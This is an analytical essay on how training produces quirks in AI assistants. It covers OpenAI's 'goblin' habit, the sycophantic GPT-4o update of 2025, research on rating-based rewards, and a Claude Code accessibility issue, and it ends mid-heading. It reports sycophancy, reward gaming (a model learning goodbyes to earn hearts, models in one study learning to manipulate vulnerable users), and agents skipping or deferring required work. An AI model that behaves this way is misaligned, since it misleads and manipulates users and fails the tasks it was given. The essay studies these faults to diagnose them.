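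A model uses the same weights whatever the prompt. An update that makes "goblin" more likely under the Nerdy prompt changes weights that also produce ordinary answers, so the word can become more likely there too. The model would learn to limit the word to the Nerdy prompt only if training favoured that distinction, and training seems to have penalised stray goblins in ordinary answers little or not at all.

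OpenAI concludes that the habit spread in this way, which would explain the parallel rises. But the rises could also have come from something else in training that favoured creatures under every prompt. The audit makes another reward signal less likely, since OpenAI mentions only one that stood out. OpenAI could have tested its conclusion by repeating the same stretch of training without the Nerdy reward. If goblins had still become more common in ordinary answers, that increase must have had another cause.

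The figures from actual use don't fit easily with parallel rises. Mentions rose about 40-fold under the Nerdy personality and 1.6-fold under Default, and they fell under Efficient and Professional. Proportional growth everywhere would have given Default an increase similar to Nerdy's. Instructions to be brief or formal might have suppressed the creatures. OpenAI may also have tracked the samples over a different stretch of training from the one that separates GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4; it doesn't say which model's training it plotted. Transfer between prompts can explain why users without the Nerdy personality saw goblins at all, but it doesn't explain why the increase varied so much between personalities.

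OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could have strengthened the habit. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so goblins become more common in the model's rollouts. OpenAI then uses some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained to imitate them already mentions goblins more often when its next round of reinforcement learning begins.

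This could also weaken the connection with the Nerdy prompt. If an example kept the playful answer but not the personality instruction that prompted it, a model would learn to mention goblins without being told to be nerdy. OpenAI doesn't say whether its examples left out the instruction.

As evidence for the loop, OpenAI reports that a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found "many" examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as overused words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples it found, whether the words were more common there than in ordinary writing, or how many of the examples came from its own models. Methods that estimate how much particular training examples contributed to an output might show whether these examples contributed to the talk of goblins.

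OpenAI wrote only that later training "can" spread a tic once it has been rewarded. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* states as fact that a feedback loop spread the habit to other modes.

### Why the first fix was not enough

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, after launching GPT-5.4, and mentions of goblins and gremlins dropped. The concentration figure suggests that the overall rate would fall by about two thirds, to 0.342 of its earlier level, if former Nerdy users began to see goblins at the same rate as everyone else. The remaining third would persist because retiring a personality removes a prompt but doesn't change the model's weights.

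OpenAI made the next two fixes in training, removing the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtering training data that contained creature words. Many uses of these words are legitimate. Deleting every example with "troll", for instance, would remove advice about dealing with internet trolls. OpenAI had evidently considered context when it judged most uses of "frog" legitimate, but it doesn't explain how the filter handled such cases.

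These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, so the habit no longer depended on users choosing Nerdy. But the increase doesn't show whether the reward or the fine-tuning examples contributed more, since GPT-5.5's training presumably included both.

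OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex's prompt that forbids the model to mention goblins, gremlins, the four other overused creatures or any other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (quoted in full in Willison, 2026).

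PC Gamer calls the instruction a "band aid solution" and doubts that OpenAI has dealt with the root cause. This is right for GPT-5.5, since the instruction suppresses the goblin talk but leaves the tendency in the weights. But OpenAI says it also removed the reward and filtered the training data, which should help models trained later. Its goblin figures stop at GPT-5.5, and it doesn't seem to have published any for a model trained entirely after those changes, so there is no public evidence that the changes worked.

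### What outsiders could check

*Goblin mode* became a joke online when people found the instruction in Codex, a day or two before OpenAI published its explanation. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects some of the theories about the cause. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few of the people rating answers were very fond of goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference. Andy Ayrey suspected that the cause was heavy training on programming problems, because engineers like to call strange software behaviour "cursed".

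The post also quotes Arena, a service that lets people compare different companies' models. Arena confirmed the habit and plotted how often GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words over time. It added that its own system had no instruction against mentioning creatures. This is the best outside evidence that the habit was real and extended beyond OpenAI's own products, but it can't show what caused it.

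The post's author spent about an hour trying to reproduce the habit through the API and mostly failed. The author ran each test ten times. When asked for a creature beginning with G, without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" in half the runs. GPT-5.5 also never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence that training from human feedback had not caused the habit, and leaned towards explaining it as a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes brought out.

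These tests were unlikely to find the fault. Users had reported creatures as metaphors in answers about ovens and other ordinary subjects, and a model can overuse such metaphors without being more likely to name a goblin when someone asks for a creature. There were also only ten runs, and a word that appears in 1% of answers has about a 90% chance of not appearing in any of ten. The author's suggestion about personas was closer to the truth, because the Nerdy prompt did bring out the habit.

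According to a later comment in the thread, Alexander was right, but OpenAI's post confirms only part of his guess. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a reward signal but doesn't say whether people or an automatic grader produced the scores, though Mother Jones writes that human evaluators ranked the responses. The source of the scores affects the remedy, because a developer would have to give human raters new instructions but could rewrite or retrain an automatic grader.

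Another commenter blamed a fault that had affected Codex's runtime environment for 100 days in late 2025, apparently the one that johnzfitch had traced to a security measure. That fault seems unlikely to explain why two thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were in the answers of one personality.

Anyone with Codex can test the instruction. OpenAI published a command that deletes every line containing "goblins" from GPT-5.5's instructions and starts Codex with the rest. A user could run the same few hundred tasks with and without that line and count the mentions of creatures, though any other instruction on the same line would disappear too. This would show how well the instruction works and how strong the habit is in GPT-5.5's weights. It wouldn't show anything about the reward signal, which only OpenAI can inspect.

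Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for seeking lighter regulation while it is still learning how its models work. It compares the goblins with an episode in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification by an employee, which tighter access controls might prevent. But OpenAI says the goblins came from its normal training process, so such controls would not have stopped them.

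### How strong is the evidence for each link?

| Link in OpenAI's explanation | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The models used creature words increasingly often | OpenAI's counts, supported by Arena's data | Strong |
| The habit was concentrated under the Nerdy personality | OpenAI's count of production traffic | Strong if the figures are right, but unchecked |
| The Nerdy reward favoured outputs with creature words | Comparison of scores on the same tasks | Fairly strong, though the size of the effect is unknown |
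| This reward made goblins more common under the Nerdy prompt | The direction of the reward and the rise during training | Likely, but without an ablation |
| The habit spread from there to other prompts | Parallel rises during training | Moderate, because a shared cause could also produce them |
| Reused rollouts strengthened it | Creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | Plausible, with no measured effect |
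| Removing the reward and filtering the data cures it | No published results | Unknown |

A controlled test of the last four links would need four training runs from the same starting point, one for each combination of keeping or removing the Nerdy reward and keeping or removing the fine-tuning examples that contain creature words. If removing the reward alone stopped the increase in goblin mentions under every prompt, that would be very strong evidence that the reward was the training cause. If the mentions still increased, the examples or some other factor would have to be responsible.

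OpenAI instead removed the reward and filtered the data for the same future models, much as it had combined several changes in the update that made ChatGPT flattering in 2025. Making both changes is a sensible way to get rid of goblins, and four full training runs would be hard to justify for a harmless verbal tic. But even if a later model never mentions a goblin, OpenAI won't be able to tell from that which of the two changes was necessary. A smaller experiment would be to continue training a single saved version of the model for a few hundred updates, once with the reward and once without, and compare how often the two resulting models mention creatures.

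## Can user ratings cause the behaviour that users then report?

OpenAI itself had designed the reward that favoured goblins. A year earlier, it had traced a more serious fault, flattery, partly to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI was right, users had helped to train the flattery they then complained about. An experiment at Meta shows that rewarding user reactions can change how a model talks, but OpenAI hasn't published a test that isolates the effect of ratings on ChatGPT's flattery.

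### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users noticed the change at once. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes one who begged for it to stop after ChatGPT said "you just said something deep as hell without flinching". Willison's favourite example came from a Reddit user who proposed a business selling "shit on a stick". The model called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and, according to the user, recommended investing $30,000 in it.

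OpenAI also described more serious behaviour, writing that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying". After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and started restoring the earlier model on Monday 28 April.

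OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal measured.

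### How an extra reward can tip the balance

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or an agreeable one. The primary reward scores the candid answer 1.0 higher, while the reward based on ratings scores the agreeable one 1.5 higher. The developer gives the ratings a weight of *w* and the primary reward the remaining 1 − *w*. The candid answer's overall lead is then

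(1 − *w*) × 1.0 − *w* × 1.5 = 1 − 2.5*w*

This is positive, meaning the candid answer scores higher, when *w* is below 0.4. The candid answer leads by 0.25 at a weight of 0.3 and trails by 0.25 at 0.5.

The same arithmetic can explain how changes that seem harmless separately do damage together. Suppose another part of the update halves the extra primary reward for candour, from 1.0 to 0.5.

| Candid answer's lead | Primary reward favours candour by 1.0 | Primary reward favours candour by 0.5 |
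|---|---|---|
| No weight on ratings | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Weight of 0.3 on ratings | +0.25 | −0.10 |

A developer who tested either change alone would find that the candid answer still won. Only the combination makes the agreeable answer score higher.

How far the model's behaviour then moves depends on how hard training pushes towards high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β is the strength of the push, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose β is 10 and the model in the example initially gives the agreeable answer 20% of the time. Training at a weight of 0.3 reduces this to about 2%. A weight of 0.41, just past the tipping point, instead raises it from 20% to 24%, and a weight of 0.5 raises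 it to 75%.

As with the goblins, training can only amplify what the model already does, so a model that almost always sticks to the facts, whatever the user believes, has almost no sycophancy to amplify. Average scores can also mislead when training pushes hard towards high scores, because a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores may outweigh many that score badly.

### Why the review missed it

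OpenAI's standard evaluations mostly looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, and the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. It launched the update based on the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the testers' impressions. It later called this "the wrong call".

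The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. If training on ratings had made the model try to please people, that change would show up as an improvement in a test based on ratings.

An average can also hide harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A release test that averages over all users could easily miss such behaviour, though the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o behaved this way.

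Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* says the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a later, less flattering account of the decision. According to The Decoder's summary, a version called "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management released it anyway. OpenAI's own post says that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the test metrics more weight than the concerns raised before release, but the accounts differ on how clear the warning was.

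OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so it promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. In its first post, it had also promised to put more weight on long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities. It later offered a Nerdy personality, whose reward led to the goblins.

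### What the diagnosis leaves open

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", wrote that each change "may have played a part", and described the ratings as "likely amplifying" the shift. These qualifications were sensible a week after the launch, but people who retell the story often drop them and say that thumbs-up data made ChatGPT sycophantic. The post reports no ablation that separates the effects of the combined changes. The most informative ablation would have been to retrain the update without the new reward.

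Memory may contribute to sycophancy. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. A more recent study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), gave 14 models messages from invented users and measured how often each model agreed when it should have corrected or questioned the user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A product that starts giving its model more of what it remembers about users could therefore become more sycophantic without any retraining.

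Signs of trouble also appeared before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in March Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. If those conversations had the same cause as the April complaints, the new reward can't have started the problem, though it may well have made it worse.

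### An experiment with the weight on user reactions

Meta ran something close to the missing ablation on its own assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts, or "Love Reactions", which users can attach to an answer. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while helpfulness stayed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Because people leave a heart on only about one message in a thousand, the researchers trained a separate model to predict which answers would get one, and used its predictions for the hearts part of the reward.

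They then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the one without the reward, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. When the researchers read the answers, the most visible difference was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. If the usual rate of one heart per thousand messages applied, the 28% gain came to about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

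Training too hard on this reward also made the model keep ending its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so the model had apparently learned to say goodbye to get one. Someone who complained about these farewells would have been reporting a fault that the model had learned from other users' hearts.

The experiment is much stronger evidence for the general mechanism than OpenAI's post, because only one thing changed. But a heart is a narrower signal than a thumbs-up, and a bubbly tone is different from agreeing with something false. The reward model's average score also closely predicted the rate of hearts in earlier A/B tests, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the assistant. This makes the score useful for forecasting what users will like, but it also means that counting user reactions provides little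 independent check on a model trained to attract them.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Ratings can encourage sycophancy only if people rate agreeable answers more highly. The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study conducted mainly at Anthropic. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices.

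Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was chosen, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

The study tested the preference model for Claude 2, which turned human and AI judgments into a reward. When users stated a misconception, the model scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer usually lost to corrections that explained the error, but it still won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. The test was deliberately severe. The researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers for each misconception and used a similar preference model to choose the most convincing one, while the plain corrections contained no explanation.

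Some kinds of sycophancy increased when Claude 2 was trained against the preference model with reinforcement learning. But when the researchers instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three kinds they measured decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pre-training and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

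Bhattacharjee and colleagues returned to HH-RLHF in 2026 and added two other datasets. Chatbot Arena contains votes from people comparing models on a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. An automatic grader scored how much each answer validated the user.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
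| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, roughly matching the modest effect Sharma and colleagues found. The preference was often strong when the user was right, for example about a factual claim, and agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

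Their results for Chatbot Arena are less reassuring. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The gap in Chatbot Arena also grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points as the stakes rose. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would mean a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Still, of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena probably most resembles ratings in a real product, because people are judging answers to their own questions.

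Even an entirely justified preference for agreement could cause problems. If most of the claims in a dataset are true, a reward learned from it may favour agreement in general, including when a user is wrong. The researchers mention this possibility but didn't train any models on the human data to test it.

The researchers did show that a reward can favour agreement without any human ratings. They asked Claude to write grading instructions for qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the supportiveness instructions, the grader rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. A small Llama model trained under 20 sets of such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate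 agreement. Qualities picked at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

### Counting "You're absolutely right!"

Programmers had a similar complaint about Claude Code. *Bug Report*, by pr337h4m, summarises issue #3382 on Claude Code's tracker, about version 1.0.51. The reporter called Claude "way too sycophantic" because it said "You're absolutely right!" or "You're absolutely correct!" in "a sizeable fraction of responses". *Claude says “You're absolutely right!” about everything* gives an example in which the user had only written "Yes please", which can't be right or wrong.

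The reporter suggested using reinforcement learning to make the model less sycophantic, changing the system prompt, or removing the phrases. These remedies would act on different parts of the system, and the report contains no evidence about which part caused the behaviour. The summary with the "Yes please" example attributes the behaviour to human raters' preference for agreeable answers. That's a reasonable guess, but counting how often a phrase appears can't confirm it.

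Counting the phrase measures a verbal habit, which may have little to do with whether the model agrees with false claims. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the phrase appears in 200 of 1,000 answers. In 150 of them the user was right, in 30 the user hadn't claimed anything, and in 20 the user was wrong. In another 60 answers Claude accepts a false claim without using the phrase. Deleting the phrase would bring the count to 0, but Claude would still accept 80 false claims. The habit would be worth fixing anyway, because it irritates people and makes real agreement harder to recognise.

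To measure sycophancy itself, a tester has to know whether the user is right. A simple method is to ask the same question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user and compare the answers. Questions with no correct answer need other measures. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which studied people making decisions with a chatbot's help, mainly measured whether the chatbot gave more reasons for the option the person already favoured than against it. It also rated flattery and agreement separately, each on a nine-point scale. Removing compliments might improve the flattery score without making the advice less one-sided.

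### How common is sycophancy in real conversations?

Models show high rates of sycophancy in tests that deliberately pressure them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which simply stating a wrong opinion led models to agree with it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. The rate should be lower in ordinary use, where people are often right or have no firm opinion.

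Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates how often Claude is sycophantic in real conversations. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, and the relationship conversations made up about a third of all the sycophantic ones. In a typical case, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Anthropic checked a small share of the grader's decisions by hand, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked the figures.

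Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Anthropic uses this to help explain the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships, where 21% of users pushed back, compared with 15% elsewhere. But if pushback raises the sycophancy rate by 9 percentage points, 6 points more pushback would raise the overall rate by only about half a point. Most of the difference must come from something else, perhaps users' one-sided stories, unless pushback has a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships.

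Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 and another new model on invented relationship scenarios that included these kinds of pressure. For each scenario, Claude wrote two responses, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles. In a test where the models continued old sycophantic conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this improvement came from the new training data, because many other things also changed between the models.

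### What a rating leaves out

A developer can turn a thumbs-up into a reward without anybody reading the conversation. With a written bug report, someone has to read it and decide what the symptom is and whether it is a fault. This takes longer, and that person may misunderstand the report, but they can also notice that an answer people liked was wrong.

Ratings don't include reasons, so a thumbs-down may mean that the answer was false, or that it was true and unwelcome. Han and colleagues found that their reward sometimes penalised the model for refusing requests it should have refused, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. A single thumbs-down also can't convey a complaint about repetition, such as the one in issue #3382.

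The users who rate responses may also not be the ones who complain. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 10% of the user discussions it examined were positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behaviour. These users have no reason to file a bug report, but they may well give a thumbs-up. The same person can also do both at different times, if they enjoy compliments at first and later tire of them. OpenAI suggested something like this in its first post, writing that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

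Anthropic used the same kind of button differently in its study. Pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one of Claude's answers shares the conversation with Anthropic, and the company searched these conversations for sycophantic behaviour to build its test. The ratings only helped Anthropic find conversations worth examining. An automatic grader, rather than the user's rating, judged whether Claude had behaved well. The grader can have biases of its own, but a developer can read its instructions and correct them.

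## What can behaviour alone reveal about training?

Many people who file bug reports blame training, even though they see only what an assistant does and, unlike developers, can't read the graders' instructions or inspect the reward signals. One report from 2026 is a useful example because it argues for a particular kind of cause and tries to rule out another.

A user called EstiShay filed issue #56079 on Claude Code's tracker about accessibility, which means making software usable for people with disabilities. The usual standard for websites is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which cover such things as the contrast between text and background, labels that a screen reader can read aloud, and controls that work without a mouse. EstiShay's project rules required "WCAG 2.2 AA minimum", where AA is the middle of three levels. Gustafson, in *LLM biased against accessible code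 (Claude Code issue #56079)*, reports that Claude Code still treated accessibility fixes as optional. When asked about this, the model called it "a values problem in how the model weighs competing priorities" rather than a lack of knowledge.

Gustafson, who works on accessibility tools, accepts this diagnosis. He calls the behaviour "a conscious choice" and thinks that models learned it from human developers, who have neglected accessibility for decades. He mentions no reply from Anthropic in his post.

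### The argument, premise by premise

The diagnosis depends on six claims:

1. The project's rules required WCAG 2.2 AA.
2. Claude received this rule.
3. Claude tends to leave accessibility work undone.
4. Claude knows how to do the work, because it performs well when reviewing code.
5. A model that has a rule, knows how to follow it and still doesn't must be giving it too little weight.
6. The model learned this from human code.

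There is little reason to doubt the wording of the rule, but Gustafson's account doesn't include what Claude Code sent to the model or how often Claude skipped the work. Counting would take some care, because "WCAG 2.2 AA" covers dozens of separate requirements, and a page could meet most of them and still fail.

Partial compliance may also be normal for coding agents. In a Microsoft Build talk reproduced in *Content tagged AI/ML*, Gustafson said that most agents' code passes about 8–25% of automatic accessibility checks without help, and only 37–60% with an instruction file. He doesn't explain where the figures come from, but if they are roughly right, EstiShay would probably have seen many failures with any agent.

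The claim that Claude already knows how to do the work looks only partly right. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 websites without asking for accessibility. They combined three harnesses (Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode) with four models, including Claude Sonnet 5. All 90 sites had accessibility faults, although 80 passed every functional test.

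The researchers then repeated 24 of these runs with a general accessibility "skill", a file of instructions that the agent can load when needed. The average accessibility score rose from 88.1 to 92.1 out of 100, but five of the 24 sites got worse. In several runs, the agents were evidently attending to accessibility but still made mistakes. They added more descriptive labels for screen readers that no longer matched the visible text, which can cause trouble for people who control a computer by voice.

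Even if Claude had the rule and the knowledge, that wouldn't prove the model gave accessibility too little weight. The rule may have had no effect because it was far back in a long session or because another instruction overrode it. And if the model does give accessibility little weight, the cause could be pre-training, example responses or rewards.

### Rival explanations for the same symptom

Most web code is inaccessible, so the model may have learned to write inaccessible code in pre-training. Smashing Magazine's *Smashing Newsletter* (2026) reports that the number of accessibility errors per page rose from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026, with poor contrast and missing labels among the usual faults. Bailey writes in *The case for an accessibility designer vibe coding* that fixing such problems with a language model means working against its training on mostly inaccessible code. A model with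 this habit would leave out labels by default, and one line in a rule file might not stop it.

The faults that Huq and colleagues found are similar to those on the wider web. All 90 sites had text with too little contrast, and 58 had controls whose name or function was not properly available to a screen reader. But this similarity is weak evidence that the faults came from pre-training. Poor contrast would probably be common whatever the cause, because an agent can't reliably tell from colour codes whether text is legible unless it calculates the contrast.

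Rewards could produce the same habit. If reinforcement learning scored coding agents only on whether their programs passed functional tests, accessibility work would earn nothing and could lower their scores. In the experiment with the general skill, functional correctness fell from 97.4% to 78.4%. If accessibility work broke features similarly during training, the reward would favour agents that left accessibility alone. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic's rewards include accessibility.

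A system prompt that favours brevity could also be responsible, if the model responds by making the smallest possible edit or mentioning fewer problems. Anthropic's length limit of April 2026 is an obvious candidate, but it had probably been withdrawn by the time EstiShay filed #56079. Hinderer (2026), in *Call for commenting on GitHub about a Claude Code inaccessibility issue*, describes opening issue #36765 on 20 March, and Laurenzo filed #42796 on 2 April. At that rate, about 464 new numbers a day, the tracker would have reached #56079 around 1 May, more than a week after Anthropic withdrew the limit. The limit could still be responsible if EstiShay was describing earlier sessions, and the system prompt may also have contained other instructions to be brief.

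The rule may also have lost influence during a long session. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave agents 12 programming requests in a row, in random order, with a rule in the project's instruction file. One rule told the agent to write passwords directly into the code to make testing easier. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke this rule more often as the session went on, even when the code contained no arguments against it. Because the order was random, harder requests at the end can't explain the increase.

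The agent may also have been deferring to existing code. Willison reports that in Anthropic's tests on small coding tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 tended to add to the existing structure when the prompt didn't say who owned the code. An agent that avoids reworking someone else's page would leave its accessibility faults in place too. Claude Fable 5.2 is a later model than the one EstiShay used, but the idea is easy to test by stating in the prompt that the user owns the code and wants it reworked.

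The blogger yunjeongiya similarly complained that assistants kept putting off work with remarks such as "This part can be handled in the next PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes). The blogger added a rule against deferring work, then asked whether the models had learned laziness from humans, whether training on human feedback had caused it, and whether users preferred such answers. The blogger concluded that all three were true, and that the way developers evaluate models was also to blame. That may be right, but each cause could produce the same remarks, so we can't tell from the remarks alone which are true.

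### Tests that could separate them

Users can run most of the useful tests themselves, because they can change the rule, the length of the session and the software around the model. The table lists the result to expect under each explanation.

| Test | Inaccessible code in pre-training | Rewards that ignore accessibility | System prompt favours brevity | Rule lost in a long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
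| Use an equally explicit security rule instead | Followed more often, if secure code was more common | Followed more often, if rewards covered security | Broken about as often | Broken about as often |
| Shorten the context | Little change | Little change | Little change | Fault mostly disappears |
| Remove the system prompt | Little change | Little change | Fault becomes rarer | Little change |
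| Have the model review its page in a new session | Finds many of the faults | Finds many of the faults | Finds them once the prompt is gone | Finds them if the rule is repeated |
| Compare base and fine-tuned open-weight models | Base model has the habit too | Habit appears or grows after RL | No difference without the instruction | No difference in short sessions |

The security rule is a good comparison because models seem to prioritise security. In Saebo and colleagues' experiments, all three models (the third was Claude Haiku 4.5) rarely broke rules that favoured security, even when comments in the code contained arguments against them. When the rule instead favoured speed over security and the comments contained arguments for security, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking it to breaking it every time by the ninth request. The researchers tested only values related to safety, so it isn't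 known how accessibility would compare.

The two rules have to be equally demanding. "Follow WCAG 2.2 AA" requires far more work than "never store a password in the code", and a model might break the larger rule more often for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would pair "every form field must have a label" with "every database query must use parameters" (a standard protection against malicious input), because each is a single requirement that a script can check.

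Large effects don't require many runs. Suppose the agent breaks the security rule in 10% of tasks and the accessibility rule in 40%. By the formula used earlier for comparing two versions, the number of tasks for each rule is

*n* = 2.80² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.30² ≈ 29

A tester could vary which of two rules is used, whether the context is short or long, and whether the system prompt includes the brevity instruction. With 30 tasks for each of the eight combinations, this makes 240 runs. The comparison for each factor can use all 240, with 120 on either side, and the tester can also see whether two factors do harm only in combination.

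If the agent followed the security rule but broke the accessibility rule in the same sessions, neither a long context nor a general instruction to be brief could fully explain the difference, since each should affect both rules similarly. But the result would fit a habit learned in pre-training just as well as one learned from rewards.

The direct API test described earlier removes the system prompt along with the harness. Huq and colleagues instead compared harnesses, each with its own prompt. Average accessibility scores were 88.9 for both Codex and Claude Code and 89.9 for OpenCode, which suggests that the harness made little difference. However, there were only 12 sites per harness, and the best and worst of three runs with the same setup differed by 6.6 points on average. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

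A tester can check whether the model has the necessary knowledge by comparing how it writes with how it reviews. The tester has the agent write a page, then opens a new session with the same rule and asks for a list of the page's accessibility faults. An automatic checker provides a second list for comparison. Without the second list, a review that finds ten real faults can look impressive even if the page has thirty. Models don't always do this kind of work well. *AccessGuru* (2025) used GPT-4, Mistral and Qwen models to correct existing web pages, and poor contrast was among the ten faults that most often remained.

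If the model finds accessibility faults in review that it left in while writing, ignorance can't explain them, but that doesn't show the model considered accessibility unimportant. A reviewer has one thing to look for, while an agent building a page has to handle accessibility along with the layout, the data and the user's other requests. The agent may also never check accessibility. None of the 90 original runs in Huq and colleagues' experiment included an accessibility check. When the researchers supplied a skill with scripts for measuring contrast, 19 of 24 runs used some accessibility check, and the share of page elements with poor contrast fell from 12.5% to 4.0%.

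### Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

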